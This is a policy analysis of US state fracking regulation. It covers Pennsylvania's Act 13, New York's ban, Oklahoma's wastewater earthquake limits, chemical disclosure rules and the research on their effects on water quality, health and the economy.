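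Act 13 also strengthened an unusual rule on water testing. Pennsylvania law presumes that a company caused any contamination found near its gas well soon after drilling. The state does not require companies to test nearby water wells before they drill, but a company needs such a test to show that the water was already polluted. Act 13 extended the presumption from 1,000 to 2,500 feet around the gas well, and from six months to a year after drilling.

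The older version seems to have worked. A study for the Center for Rural Pennsylvania, which Richardson and colleagues cite, came out a month after Act 13 passed. It found that 90% of water wells within 1,000 feet of a gas well had been tested before drilling, compared with 41% at 3,000 feet. Companies might have tested the closest wells anyway, but the presumption gave them a strong reason to do so.

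Pennsylvania kept revising its rules after 2012. Regulations it proposed in 2013 took effect in 2016 and banned open waste pits at fracked well sites.

### New York: pause, study, ban

New York lies over the same shale as Pennsylvania, and in 2008 it seemed about to follow Pennsylvania into large-scale fracking. The company Anschutz had spent almost $5 million on drilling rights to 22,000 acres. The legislature passed a bill by large majorities to set the spacing of new wells. Governor David Paterson approved it in July, but he also told the state's environmental agency to update its 1992 review of oil and gas drilling. Companies could not begin large-scale fracking until the agency finished.

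The pause gave opponents time to organize, and they now had the easier task of defending the status quo. Legislators introduced 18 bills on fracking in 2009 and 2010, up from one in the previous two years. Many people worried about New York City's drinking water, because part of the area that supplies it lies above the shale. Paterson ordered further review in December 2010. Landowners who hoped for royalties accused the state of dragging out the process for political reasons, and in 2014 they sued to speed it up.

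That December, Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a ban after a health review that drew on studies from Pennsylvania and other drilling states. The environmental agency made the ban official in 2015, and the legislature wrote it into law in 2020. It applies to fracking jobs that use at least 300,000 gallons of water, so New York's many conventional wells could keep operating. In 2024 the state banned fracking with carbon dioxide, which a company had proposed to use instead of water.

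In one sense New York did what the laboratory theory recommends, letting another state go first and looking at the results before it decided. But the pause began before there was much evidence from Pennsylvania, and by the time the evidence arrived the politics had changed. It is hard to say how much the health review persuaded the governor and how much it served to justify a decision that had become popular.

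### Oklahoma: limits after the earthquakes

Oklahoma's main problem was wastewater. Many of its oil wells bring up large amounts of salty water that was already in the rock, and companies inject this water into deep disposal wells. Earthquakes became much more common after 2009, and one of magnitude 5.7 damaged homes near the town of Prague in November 2011. The Oklahoma Corporation Commission, which regulates the industry, began screening some new disposal wells for earthquake risk in 2013 but left most existing wells alone. The state's geological survey did not say until April 2015 that injection was very likely causing most of the earthquakes.

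The commission had started to tighten its approach the month before, when it told operators of about 350 wells in earthquake-prone areas to prove that they were not injecting too deep or change how they operated. In early 2016 it set regional limits, telling the operators of more than 600 wells across more than 10,000 square miles to cut their injection to about 40% below the 2014 level. After a magnitude 5.8 earthquake near Pawnee that September, it ordered operators to shut wells close to the epicenter. It later issued separate guidelines for earthquakes caused by fracking itself.

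The commission's legal power was in doubt for part of this period. In late 2015, SandRidge Energy, one of the larger operators, at first refused to follow the commission's instructions. The legislature passed a law in 2016 to confirm that the commission could act.

Other states acted sooner than Oklahoma. Richardson and colleagues report that by early 2013, Arkansas had stopped deep injection across 600 square miles around a suspect fault, and Ohio had temporarily closed several disposal wells near earthquakes. Oklahoma's regulators had neighboring Arkansas as an example for years before they imposed regional limits of their own. They also had far more to lose by following it, because many of Oklahoma's oil fields could not operate without its thousands of disposal wells, while Ohio had closed only a few of its more than 100.

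### Bans where there was little to drill

In May 2012, Vermont became the first state to ban fracking. It had no gas wells, and its only potential shale gas lay in a small area in the northwest. Washington had no commercial oil or gas production when it banned fracking in 2019.

Maryland gave up somewhat more. Its two westernmost counties lie over the Marcellus shale, which also extends under Pennsylvania and New York, although Maryland had the fewest gas wells of the 27 states in the Resources for the Future statistics. The state began studying fracking in 2011, imposed a pause in 2015 and banned it in 2017. Governor Larry Hogan, a Republican who had earlier been open to drilling under strict rules, signed the ban.

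California is a major oil state, but fracking accounted for only a small share of its output. The state passed its first comprehensive fracking law in September 2013, according to the law firm BakerHostetler, and its regulators formally ended permits for new fracking in 2024.

Money explains much of this pattern. *The Governance of Fracking* (2022) attributes the acceptance of fracking in much of the United States partly to private ownership of minerals, which lets landowners collect royalties. It also cites the jobs and tax revenue that Texas, North Dakota and Pennsylvania gained. But New York's landowners could have collected royalties too, so money cannot be the whole explanation.

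Vermont and Washington had so little oil and gas to drill for that their bans show almost nothing about what a ban prevents. New York offers a better comparison because companies drill the same shale just across the border in Pennsylvania.

### Whether states copied one another

The rules that spread fastest required companies to disclose their fracking chemicals. At least 15 states adopted such rules between 2010 and 2012. *Disclosing Influence* (Baka, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) studied where the wording came from by measuring how much text 29 states' rules shared with one another and with two model bills. One came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative state legislators and companies, and the other from the Environmental Defense Fund.

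The researchers found little trace of ALEC's bill in the states' rules and more of the environmental group's. But the rules resembled one another more closely than they resembled the environmental group's bill. Colorado was the main leader, followed by Pennsylvania. In Penn State's *Fracking bill analysis reveals how states may influence each other's policies*, Jennifer Baka said the team had expected ALEC to have substantial influence. She suspected that associations of state oil and gas regulators had helped the rules spread.

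ALEC has claimed a larger role. Its *Regulatory Reform* recounts that Texas passed a disclosure law in 2011, that ALEC adopted it as a model that December, and that Pennsylvania followed in 2012. Even on this account, the model began as one state's law. Four of the other states ALEC listed had only introduced versions of the bill.

Disclosure rules were easy to adopt because environmental groups were demanding them and part of the industry supported them. Evidence that the rules worked probably had little to do with their spread, since most of these states acted within about two years, before anyone could have learned much about whether disclosure changed what companies did.

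States copied each other less on other subjects. Pennsylvania and Colorado both raised their minimum distance from buildings to 500 feet, but West Virginia, which revised its law at about the same time, required only 250 feet between a gas well and a water well, half what Pennsylvania required. Richardson and colleagues found that new rules were usually stricter than the ones they replaced, but saw no general convergence. Baka and colleagues found that even disclosure rules often differed between neighboring states over the same shale.

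The differences have grown since then. Wiseman, Coleman and Righetti describe a 2019 Colorado statute that requires the state to regulate the environmental harms of oil and gas production more broadly. Colorado's regulators then required wells to be at least 2,000 feet from homes and schools, with exceptions. That is four times the 2013 distance. Texas never adopted anything similar.

States were slow to limit wastewater injection and tended to wait until they had earthquakes of their own. Texas restricted deep injection in parts of its largest oil region in 2021, after earthquakes there had become more frequent. Oklahoma had set regional limits five years earlier.

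Who had influence inside a state also mattered. Cook, a political scientist, used interviews to study why Colorado, Wyoming and Louisiana regulated fracking differently. He found that the views of agency staff and of favored outside groups, often from the industry, helped explain the differences.

### Whether states were the right regulators

Hannah Wiseman, a law professor who also worked on the Resources for the Future comparison, thinks the states left serious gaps. *Risk and Response in Fracturing Policy* (Wiseman 2013) argued that public debate had focused on injecting fluid, which is only one stage of building a well, and gave too little attention to chemical spills, new kinds of waste, and methane that can enter groundwater during drilling. *A Market Approach to Regulating the Energy Revolution* (Dana and Wiseman 2014) added that careless work had caused contamination even in states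 with updated rules, and that thousands of abandoned wells could leak. Dana and Wiseman proposed an alternative that used bonds and insurance to give companies a financial reason to be careful.

Wiseman also criticized the laboratory theory itself, arguing in *Regulatory Islands* (2014) that state officials often do not know what rules other states have, let alone how well those rules work. She called such states "laboratories on islands" and said the problem was worst in technical fields like fracking. She wanted the federal government to pay for collecting and comparing state rules, even in fields it does not regulate. The Resources for the Future team had also found state rules hard to locate because they were scattered across state codes or hidden in individual permits.

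Baka sees her findings as evidence against this picture of isolated states. But those findings cover only disclosure, where most states relied on FracFocus, a public website developed with money from the federal Department of Energy. Wiseman had pointed out that states that share information well often have federal help.

David Spence, another law professor, defended the states' leading role in *Federalism, regulatory lags, and the political economy of energy production* (2013). He concluded that most of fracking's harms stay close to the well, which weakens a standard argument for federal regulation, that one state's activity harms people in another. Noise and the industrialization of a neighborhood are local, and he thought such effects might be the most significant. Water use matters more in dry parts of Texas than in New York. He thought states and towns should settle disputes between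 people who earn royalties and people who only live with the drilling. He made an exception for methane, because it warms the climate wherever it escapes.

Spence's argument is a good reason to let states regulate, but it does not guarantee that they will regulate well. A state may collect taxes from drilling while the harm falls on a few towns with little influence in the capital.

The argument is also weaker for wastewater, which companies can move across state lines. Pennsylvania operators sent much of theirs to disposal wells in Ohio, which charged 20 cents a barrel for wastewater from outside the disposal well's area and 5 cents for local waste. Rivers also cross state lines, and in 2021 the Delaware River Basin Commission, a joint body of four states and the federal government, banned fracking throughout the river's basin, including part of northeastern Pennsylvania. States can deal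 with some shared problems through bodies like this one, although Congress must approve the compacts that create them.

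## Whether disclosure rules changed what drillers did

Researchers have studied the effects of state fracking chemical disclosure rules in unusual detail. These rules require companies to report what they do without telling them what to do, an approach that state AI safety laws also use. The best evidence suggests that the fracking rules reduced water pollution, though probably not by getting companies to change the chemicals they had to disclose.

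### What companies had to report

Some federal laws required limited disclosure, but none required companies to report the detailed composition of their fracking fluid, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August 2010 Wyoming became the first state to require such reporting. According to *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws*, a Harvard review by Konschnik, Holden and Shasteen (2013), a company applying to drill had to list each additive, the compounds in it and their Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) numbers, which are standard identifiers for chemicals. After completing the well, it had to report the amounts it had used.

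FracFocus, the public website that most states came to rely on, opened in April 2011. Two organizations of state officials, the Groundwater Protection Council and the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, created it with the industry. *The Private Role in Public Fracturing Disclosure and Regulation* (Wiseman 2013) notes that they did so amid early threats of federal intervention. Participation was voluntary at first. In a paper for Resources for the Future, Zhongmin Wang found that larger companies were more likely to volunteer because the public was more aware of them. Wang concluded that voluntary programs are unlikely to work when many companies are little known.

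States soon made disclosure compulsory. In 2012 they adopted such rules at a rate of one or more a month, according to the Environmental Defense Fund. By April 2013, 18 states required disclosure, and 11 of them directed or allowed companies to file on FracFocus.

Each filing covers one well and gives the operator's name, the well's exact location and depth, the dates of the fracking job and the volume of water. It also lists the fluid's ingredients, usually with their CAS numbers, suppliers and maximum concentrations. Louisiana gave companies 20 days after completing a well to file, while Colorado gave them 60 days after completion or 120 days from the start of fracking, whichever came first. A neighbor who wanted to test a water well before the fracking began would therefore often learn too late which chemicals to look for.

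### Trade secrets

States let companies withhold the identity of a chemical that is a trade secret. Most states define a trade secret as information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The filing still shows how much of the chemical the company used but leaves out its name and CAS number.

Wyoming required a company to justify a trade-secret claim in writing to a state official. On FracFocus, companies decided for themselves what to withhold, nobody checked, and the public could not challenge a claim through the site. Konschnik and colleagues reported that companies withheld about 20% of the chemicals. Some claims were hard to believe because companies had published the same information elsewhere. For a foaming product called Supermax, filings at nine or more wells listed three ingredients by name and another as proprietary,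 while filings at four other wells listed 22 ingredients and kept none secret.

The review compared two federal programs to show that procedure matters. One requires companies to justify secrecy claims when they file and lets anyone challenge those claims, and fewer than 1% of facilities have made one. The other did not require a justification, and a 1992 report found secrecy claims in more than a quarter of the notices that companies filed about substantial risks. The programs cover different information, so procedure may not explain the whole gap.

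FracFocus had more basic faults too. It did not notify states when a filing arrived or show when it was submitted, so most states could not enforce their deadlines. Visitors could open only one well's form at a time. Konschnik and colleagues also cite a check of Texas filings from July 2012, which found that 29% of the CAS numbers did not exist. FracFocus later fixed some of these problems, and in May 2015 it began releasing its data in machine-readable form.

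Wyoming's stricter procedure did not prevent weak secrecy claims either. The state approved 50 requests in 2010 and 2011, nearly all it received, according to a court petition by Earthjustice, an environmental law firm. Its clients sued in 2012 to obtain the chemical names. In *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Oil & Gas Conservation Commission* (2014), the Wyoming Supreme Court held that judges must decide such claims themselves instead of deferring to the agency, and that the agency must prove secrecy is justified. The court also adopted a narrow federal definition, under which a trade secret must be directly tied to making a product and result from innovation or substantial effort.

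Halliburton and the state had argued that competitors could work out a whole recipe from its ingredients. The court did not decide whether a single ingredient could qualify as a trade secret, and the parties settled in 2015 before any court did. Earthjustice's *Wyoming to Strengthen Fracking Chemical Disclosure in Response to Citizen Pressure* reports that the state agreed to demand detailed factual support for each claim.

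Companies also seem to claim secrecy partly to avoid scrutiny. Jiang (2024), in *Comply or Explain*, found that companies that were not innovative withheld more chemicals where nobody was monitoring nearby. *Environmental Transparency and Value Appropriation from Innovation*, which covers more than five million ingredient entries from over 170,000 wells, found less secrecy in congressional districts with more support for environmental regulation, even though local politics should not affect a recipe's commercial value. But it also found that this pattern was stronger for companies whose recipes suited their own rock and were hard for competitors to exploit, which suggests that some of the secrets had commercial value.

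### Water quality after the rules

*Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) is the most thorough study of what disclosure achieved. The researchers assembled 325,351 measurements of bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, which are abundant in the salty water that comes up from fracked wells. The measurements were taken in surface water, mostly rivers and streams, across 2,209 watersheds in 16 states between 2006 and 2019. Public agencies and other groups had collected them, so the researchers did not have to rely on company reports.

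Road salt, farming and rain also affect these substances, so a simple comparison of before and after would mislead. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (change in watersheds with fracking) − (change in nearby watersheds without it)

If chloride fell by 8% in the fracked watersheds and rose by 2% in the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 10%. The statistical model compared each monitoring station with itself over time, adjusting for the weather and for changes across the whole state that month. A second version adjusted for monthly changes across smaller river basins instead.

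After the disclosure rules took effect, concentrations fell by 14% relative to unfracked watersheds in the same state, and by 9% relative to those in the same small basin. Chloride, barium and strontium declined, but bromide showed no clear change. Some of the unfracked watersheds lay downstream of fracked ones and may have received their pollution, which would hide part of the effect. Keeping only watersheds on higher ground raised the estimated declines to about 17%.

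Several checks support the result. Phosphorus, fecal bacteria and dissolved oxygen, which have little to do with fracking wastewater, showed no consistent change. Salt levels did not fall significantly in watersheds that had only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover. Salt levels tend to peak three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater, and that peak was 22% smaller after the rules. Spills and similar incidents became about 5 or 6% less common in four states with data on them. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but more than 90% of the improvement came from polluting less at the wells they did drill.

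The researchers cannot fully rule out that fracking was becoming cleaner anyway, because 13 of the 16 rules took effect between January 2011 and March 2013, leaving only modest differences in timing to compare. They found no sign that fracked watersheds were improving faster before the rules, and adjusting for other state rules on wastewater and well construction made little difference. Informal changes are harder to adjust for. In Pennsylvania, which supplied more than a quarter of the measurements, companies agreed to stop using 15 wastewater treatment plants a year before the state's disclosure rule took effect.

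The size of the effect is also puzzling. *Large-Sample Evidence on the Impact of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development*, by the same researchers, had found that new fracked wells raised salt concentrations only very slightly. The later estimate of 9 to 14% is a share of all the salt in the water, including salt from sources other than fracking. Both findings can be right if many wells each add a little salt, but the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

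### How publicity might have worked

Bonetti and colleagues think the rules worked by exposing companies to public pressure. They cite a 2011 International Energy Agency estimate that handling wastewater properly adds about $1.6 million to the cost of a well, when a whole well costs between $4 million and $12 million. A company might still pay that to avoid protests, lawsuits or a ban.

After the rules took effect, local newspapers ran more articles on fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups reported more volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in places that already had a local newspaper or environmental group. It also improved more where publicly traded companies, which tend to face more scrutiny, owned a larger share of the wells.

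This is good evidence that publicity mattered, but newspapers and environmental groups may be more common in places where companies would have become more careful anyway. The study also doesn't show which part of a filing mattered. The rules made it easier to find out who was drilling, where and when, and Colorado, Montana and Utah put their separate well completion reports online at about the same time. People may have responded mostly to learning that a well was nearby.

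A study of shopping habits supports the same conclusion. Households in affected areas bought more bottled water after disclosure, according to Chicago Booth Review's *When Fracking Chemicals Are Disclosed, Consumers Take Note*. Planetizen reports that the increase averaged 13% and was largest, by a small margin, in counties with full disclosure. Buying bottled water may protect a family, but the family pays for it, and it gives the driller little reason to change.

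### What happened to the chemicals

Companies also reported using fewer hazardous chemicals once they had to disclose them. Robert Fetter found this in *Fracking, Toxics, and Disclosure* (2022), and Bonetti and colleagues found it too.

It is hard to know how much of that decline was real. Before the rules, most of the available data came from companies that volunteered it, and their fluids may have been unusually clean. After the rules, a company could make its fluid look safer by declaring the most toxic ingredients secret. A real decline would still benefit workers and anyone near a spill, but it does not seem to explain the cleaner rivers. Bonetti and colleagues found that water quality improved about as much where the reported fluids had become less toxic as where they had changed little.

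Pennsylvania does have data from before public disclosure, because companies there had to report their chemicals to the state for 14 months before the public could see the filings. In *Learning by Viewing?* (2021), Fetter, Steck and colleagues used this data to study whether companies copied one another once the filings became public. They found that companies moved toward the mixes used in more productive wells. According to NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019), less productive companies caught up with the leaders, while the leaders experimented less.

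Because the records began before publication, the researchers could separate the effect of publishing the information from the effect of requiring companies to report it. They could less easily separate copying from other ways companies learn, such as hiring the same contractors. The evidence also comes from only one state. Still, the findings support the industry's claim that disclosure can give away something valuable. They do not show that copying made drilling cleaner, since a mix that produces more gas is not necessarily safer.

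### When disclosure works

The fracking studies suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on whether people outside the company can use what it publishes. Most residents cannot do much with a list of CAS numbers. For *Use of Fracking Information Disclosure Policies to Reduce Uncertainty in Risk-Based Decisions*, Lonnquist and Gallagher (2021) interviewed people in Pennsylvania communities with fracking and found that they felt they lacked complete and understandable information about the risks. Comparing wells was difficult until SkyTruth, an environmental group, built a searchable database from the FracFocus forms. Bonetti and colleagues found further declines in salt as FracFocus became easier to use, which suggests that a common format is worth the effort.

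Someone also has to measure the harm independently, because the filings list what a company pumps down a well but not what comes back up or what it spills. Researchers could tell that pollution had fallen only because others were already testing the rivers. They could rarely trace pollution in a watershed to a particular company, though, so a careful driller might be blamed for a careless neighbor's pollution.

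Finally, the people who learn about the harm need some way to put pressure on the company. *Falling Through the Cracks* (McFeeley, 2014) reports that more than 15 million Americans lived within a mile of a recently drilled well, but living near a well does not by itself give someone influence over the driller. Local newspapers and organized groups seem to have provided some of that influence. Disclosure is likely to have less effect in places that have neither, or when the companies are private and little known.

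### Whether disclosure replaced standards

Critics worry that disclosure let states appear to act while putting off harder decisions. The Harvard Environmental Law Program observed that the new state oil and gas laws focused "early and often" on disclosing chemicals, although much of the danger came from wastewater, spills and faulty wells. The industry had reason to prefer state disclosure rules, since they weakened the case for the federal FRAC Act.

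States that required disclosure often tightened other rules as well, as Pennsylvania did in 2012. The improvement in water quality held up after adjusting for other rules, so disclosure probably added to their effect. Disclosure can also help where stronger measures have no chance of passing, as IESE, the business school where Bonetti teaches, points out.

None of these studies can show what states would have done if disclosure had not been an option, so disclosure may have delayed stronger rules in some states. It could not replace standards on problems that the filings did not cover. Oklahoma began requiring chemical disclosure in January 2013, but the filings did not show how much wastewater companies were pumping into disposal wells, and the state still had to order them to inject less.

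## What was learned about harms and benefits, and when

Companies drilled and probably fracked about 275,000 wells in the United States between 2000 and 2013, according to EPA's *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (2016), the agency's national assessment of the risks to drinking water. Most of the main studies of fracking's effects appeared after those wells were drilled. The table shows the studies' dates alongside a rough running total of wells, calculated from EPA's estimates of new wells per year, which end in 2015.

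| Date | What researchers reported | Wells fracked since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | More methane in water wells near Pennsylvania gas wells | about 200,000 |
| December 2013 | More underweight babies near Pennsylvania gas wells | about 275,000 |
| Early 2015 | National gains from cheaper gas; wastewater as the likely cause of most Oklahoma earthquakes | about 310,000 |
| December 2016 | Harm to drinking water at every stage of fracking, but no national rate | more than 320,000 |
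| December 2017 | Lower birth weights near wells, from 1.1 million births | more than 320,000 |
| August 2023 | More asthma attacks and childhood lymphoma near wells | more than 320,000 |

### Drinking water

In May 2011 Stephen Osborn and colleagues at Duke University published one of the first systematic studies of water near fracked wells. They measured methane in 60 water wells in northeastern Pennsylvania and nearby parts of New York. Water in areas with active gas wells averaged 17 times as much methane as water elsewhere. They found no sign of fracking fluid, so the gas had more likely escaped through faulty well casing than through cracks in the shale. But the researchers had no tests from before the drilling, and methane occurs naturally in the region's groundwater, so critics could argue that much of the gas was already there.

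Congress urged EPA in 2009 to study fracking and drinking water, and the agency finished the study in December 2016. It reviewed about 1,200 sources and covered the stages of water use in fracking, from withdrawal to disposal. EPA counted any change in the quality or quantity of drinking water as an impact, and it found impacts at every stage. Some were temporary, while others left private wells unusable.

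Fracking's effects on water varied a great deal. In Pennsylvania's Allegheny River basin, poorly treated wastewater added bromide to the river, which led to more hazardous by-products when at least one downstream plant disinfected drinking water. In Louisiana, water wells ran dry in 2011 after a drought and heavy pumping, some of it for fracking. Fracking accounted for less than 1% of water use in most of the 401 counties EPA studied, but at least 10% in 26 of them.

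EPA could not say how often any of this happened. It estimated that about 3,900 public water systems, serving more than 8.6 million people, had a fracked well within a mile of their water source at some point between 2000 and 2013. That is an estimate of how many people might be at risk, not of how many drank contaminated water.

EPA's June 2015 draft carried a headline about the absence of "widespread, systemic impacts". EPA's outside science advisers later questioned that conclusion. When EPA released its final report in 2016, it replaced the headline with the statement that fracking activities "can impact drinking water resources under some circumstances", as APM Reports noted. The American Petroleum Institute called the revision an "abandonment of science", according to Oil and Gas Journal's *EPA releases final report on fracing, drinking water* (2016).

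The advisers had the better argument, because EPA could not estimate a national rate of contamination and so had little basis for saying that contamination was not widespread. The draft repeated the weakness of the 2004 coalbed study by treating a shortage of confirmed cases as evidence of safety. The final wording is easier to defend but much less informative, since a single contaminated well would make it true. Bonetti and colleagues have since measured fracking's effect on rivers and streams, but no comparable national record exists for private water wells.

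### Health near wells

Pennsylvania had two completed fracked wells in 2005 and 12,903 by December 2020, according to Talbott, Arena and colleagues (2025) in *Cumulative Exposure to Unconventional Natural Gas Development*. Many of the best-known health studies come from Pennsylvania because it had a sudden boom and detailed birth records.

The economist Elaine Hill was among the first to use those records. Her paper *Shale Gas Development and Infant Health* (2013) found that low birth weight became more common among babies born close to new gas wells. It did not appear in a journal until 2018. Other early studies disagreed about which problem the wells might be causing. *Perinatal Outcomes and Unconventional Natural Gas Operations in Southwest Pennsylvania* (Stacy, Brink and colleagues, 2015) examined 15,451 births. Among mothers with the most wells nearby, 6.5% had babies who were small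 for their stage of pregnancy, compared with 4.8% of those with the fewest. The study found no link to premature birth. *The human health effects of unconventional oil and gas development (UOGD)* summarizes the results of another Pennsylvania team, which found a link to premature birth but not to babies being small for their stage of pregnancy.

The strongest birth study, *Hydraulic fracturing and infant health* (Currie, Greenstone and Meckel, 2017), used records of more than 1.1 million Pennsylvania births from 2004 to 2013 to compare babies born near fracking sites with babies born farther away, before and after fracking began. It also compared siblings whose mother had lived near an active site during some pregnancies but not others, because families near wells may differ from other families in ways that affect their babies' health.

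Babies whose mothers lived within 1 kilometer of a fracking site were 25% more likely to have a low birth weight, according to a summary of the study by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. The effect was a third to a half as large between 1 and 3 kilometers, and the researchers found little or none beyond that. About 29,000 American babies a year are born to mothers living within 1 kilometer of a site. The study did not establish whether polluted air, polluted water or something else was responsible. Hill and Lala Ma later found lower birth weights and more premature births where companies had drilled near the public water source, which suggests that drilling affects babies at least partly through water.

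Under pressure from families, Pennsylvania agreed in 2019 to pay for its own studies, according to WHYY's *A Pennsylvania study suggests links between fracking and asthma, lymphoma in children*. The University of Pittsburgh's *Presentation on Hydraulic Fracturing Epidemiology Research Studies* (2023) gives the results for the southwest of the state, based on 46,676 asthma attacks, 185,849 births and 498 cases of childhood cancer.

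People with asthma were four to five times as likely to have an attack if they lived near wells that were producing gas. The researchers found no link while companies were preparing a site, drilling or fracking, even though those stages involve heavy trucks and diesel engines. They had far more opportunity to detect an effect during production, because the median well took 104 days to drill and 12 days to frack, then produced gas for about six years.

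The team found that babies near active wells weighed 20 to 40 grams less, which usually has little effect on a baby's health. It found no clear link to premature birth. Children who lived within a mile of a well were five to seven times as likely to develop lymphoma as children with no well within five miles. Lymphoma is rare in children, so this would raise the rate from about 12 in a million to between 60 and 85. The team found no link to leukemia, brain cancer or bone cancers, including Ewing sarcoma, which had worried local families most, but it had only 20 cases of Ewing sarcoma to study.

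The lymphoma result is very uncertain. In the journal version, Talbott and colleagues estimated that the odds of lymphoma were 7.7 times as high for children living between half a mile and a mile from a well. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.01 to 59, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no increase to odds 59 times as high. Earlier studies also linked wells to a different cancer. In one, Pennsylvania children with a well within 2 kilometers of their birth home had about twice the odds of the most common childhood leukemia. Talbott's team did not find that association.

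The Pittsburgh researchers used distance from wells as a substitute for measured exposure and treated all wells as alike. They said their methods could not show causation, and industry groups criticized their assumptions and data (Fortune, 2023). There is fairly good evidence that living very close to a fracked well lowers birth weight, but the evidence on cancer justifies further study more than a firm conclusion.

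Birth defects are a newer concern. In *Structural birth defects and exposure to oil and gas wells during pregnancy*, Stone, Mayo and colleagues (2026) write that earlier research linked birth defects to fracked wells. They examined whether the same is true of California's mostly conventional wells. Their study covers babies born between 1997 and 2011, the youngest of whom were about 14 when it was published.

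### Oklahoma's earthquakes

Oklahoma's earthquakes were easier to study than groundwater or disease because seismometers had recorded decades of low seismic activity before earthquakes became more frequent. The earthquakes considered here are those of magnitude 3 or more, which people nearby can usually feel.

| Period | Earthquakes |
|---|---|
| 1976–2007 | about 1 a year |
| 2008–2013 | 44 a year on average |
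| 2014 | 585 |
| 2015 | 903 |
| 2016 | 623 |
| 2017 | 302 |
| 2018 | 203 |
| 2019 | 62 |

The 2014 count comes from *Seismicity Rates in Oklahoma*, and the others come from Insurance Journal (2019) and OK Energy Today's *Number of strong earthquakes continues to drop in Oklahoma* (2020).

Fracking itself caused few of Oklahoma's earthquakes. The largest that scientists have traced to it in the state had a magnitude of 3.6, according to the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) in *Oklahoma has had a surge of earthquakes since 2009*. Wastewater disposal caused most of them, and less than 10% of what companies injected was used fracking fluid. If the water reaches a fault, it raises the pressure inside and counteracts the friction that holds the two sides in place. USGS compares this to switching on an air hockey table, which lets the puck slide. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration,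 the rock beneath Oklahoma's disposal layers has faults that respond easily to such changes, and earthquakes would be much less common without them.

Scientists had known since the 1960s, when they studied a waste well at the Rocky Mountain Arsenal in Colorado, that injecting fluid underground could cause earthquakes. In 2013 Katie Keranen and colleagues linked Oklahoma's damaging 2011 earthquake to disposal wells. That October, federal and state seismologists were still studying "possible links", according to KGOU's *Oklahoma Quakes Continue As Researchers Study Unnatural Tremors For Disposal Well Links* (2013). In the spring of 2014 they jointly warned that the chance of a damaging earthquake had risen significantly. The state survey itself only made the link to disposal wells in 2015, six years after the surge in earthquakes began. By then, little of the delay could be explained by a lack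 of measurements.

The number of earthquakes fell after 2015 as companies injected less wastewater. State limits contributed, but oil prices had also halved by early 2015, which gave companies less reason to drill, so the counts alone do not show how much of the decline was due to the limits. The danger peaked later than the count did. Oklahoma had three earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in 2016, more than in any previous year on record, according to *Induced Seismicity in Oklahoma*.

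### Cheaper gas and local incomes

The first broad estimate of the economic gains came in 2015. Hausman and Kellogg (2015), in *Welfare and Distributional Implications of Shale Gas*, worked out what natural gas would have cost in 2013 if producers had still faced the supply conditions of 2007. They concluded that the boom had cut the price by $3.45 per thousand cubic feet, or 47%. They then added up the yearly gains and losses:

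$74 billion gained by gas users − $30 billion lost by owners of existing wells + $4 billion gained from new wells = $48 billion

That is about $150 per person, or a third of 1% of the economy. Other plausible assumptions changed the total by up to about 20%. The total leaves out environmental damage, which Hausman and Kellogg lacked the data to add up. They estimated the net cost of greenhouse gases alone at $3 billion to $28 billion in 2013. The economic gain exceeds even the higher figure, but that comparison omits damage to water and health.

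These gains spread well beyond the drilling areas. Pipelines connect most of the country's gas markets, so households in New York could benefit from cheap gas while their state banned fracking. The effects on birth weight, by contrast, were concentrated within a few kilometers of the wells.

People who live near drilling also gained on average. *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Hydraulic Fracturing* (Bartik, Currie and colleagues, 2016) compared areas where the shale was well suited to fracking with other areas over the same deposits. Incomes rose by about 7%, employment by 10% and house prices by 6%, according to EPIC. The researchers estimated that crime, noise and other local problems cost the average household $1,000 to $1,600 a year, leaving a net gain of $1,300 to $1,900.

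The researchers inferred these values from how wages, house prices and population responded to fracking. Those responses can reflect only the harms residents knew about. Currie and Greenstone, who worked on both studies, published the evidence on birth weight the following year, so families who had already bought homes near wells could not have taken it into account. The average also does not show the large differences between places, and between households with and without mineral rights.

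The climate effects are harder to judge. Cheap gas helped push coal's share of American electricity from about half in 2005 to a third in 2015. A gas plant emits about half as much carbon dioxide as a coal plant for the same amount of electricity, and much less of the pollution that damages lungs. But natural gas is mostly methane, and some of it leaks before anyone burns it. In 2011 Robert Howarth and colleagues at Cornell University estimated that 3.6% to 7.9% of shale gas escaped, enough to make shale gas worse for the climate than coal over 20 years.

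Later measurements gave a lower figure. In 2018 a team led by Ramón Alvarez of the Environmental Defense Fund estimated that the American oil and gas supply chain leaked 2.3% of gas production, about 60% more than EPA's estimate. Over the first 20 years, leaks of that size roughly double the warming caused by burning the gas, which removes most of its climate advantage over coal. Over a century, gas still causes clearly less warming than coal, because methane breaks down much faster than carbon dioxide. The benefit also depends on how much coal the gas replaced, which Hausman and Kellogg considered uncertain.

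### Why the evidence came late

The most avoidable delay came from not testing water before drilling. EPA cited the disputes in Dimock, Pennsylvania, and Parker County, Texas, as cases where investigators struggle to separate fracking from other possible causes. Its 2011 study plan included before-and-after tests at two sites, but the agency never carried them out. If Congress had kept fracking in the injection program, EPA could have required such tests for a permit. States could have required them too, but most had not by 2013.

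The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Science/Fiction* quotes the EPA as saying that it could not determine whether fracking had contaminated certain water supplies, partly because legal settlements were sealed. A federal rule could hardly have stopped families and companies from settling privately, but it could have required companies to report complaints and test results to regulators before settling.

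Companies also withheld the identity of at least one chemical at more than 70% of the wells in EPA's FracFocus data, and the share was 92% in a later count. Congress could have given health researchers confidential access to the full lists. But EPA found toxicity values that met its standards for only 173 of the 1,606 chemicals it identified in fracking fluid and wastewater, so even with complete lists, researchers would have lacked those values for most of the chemicals.

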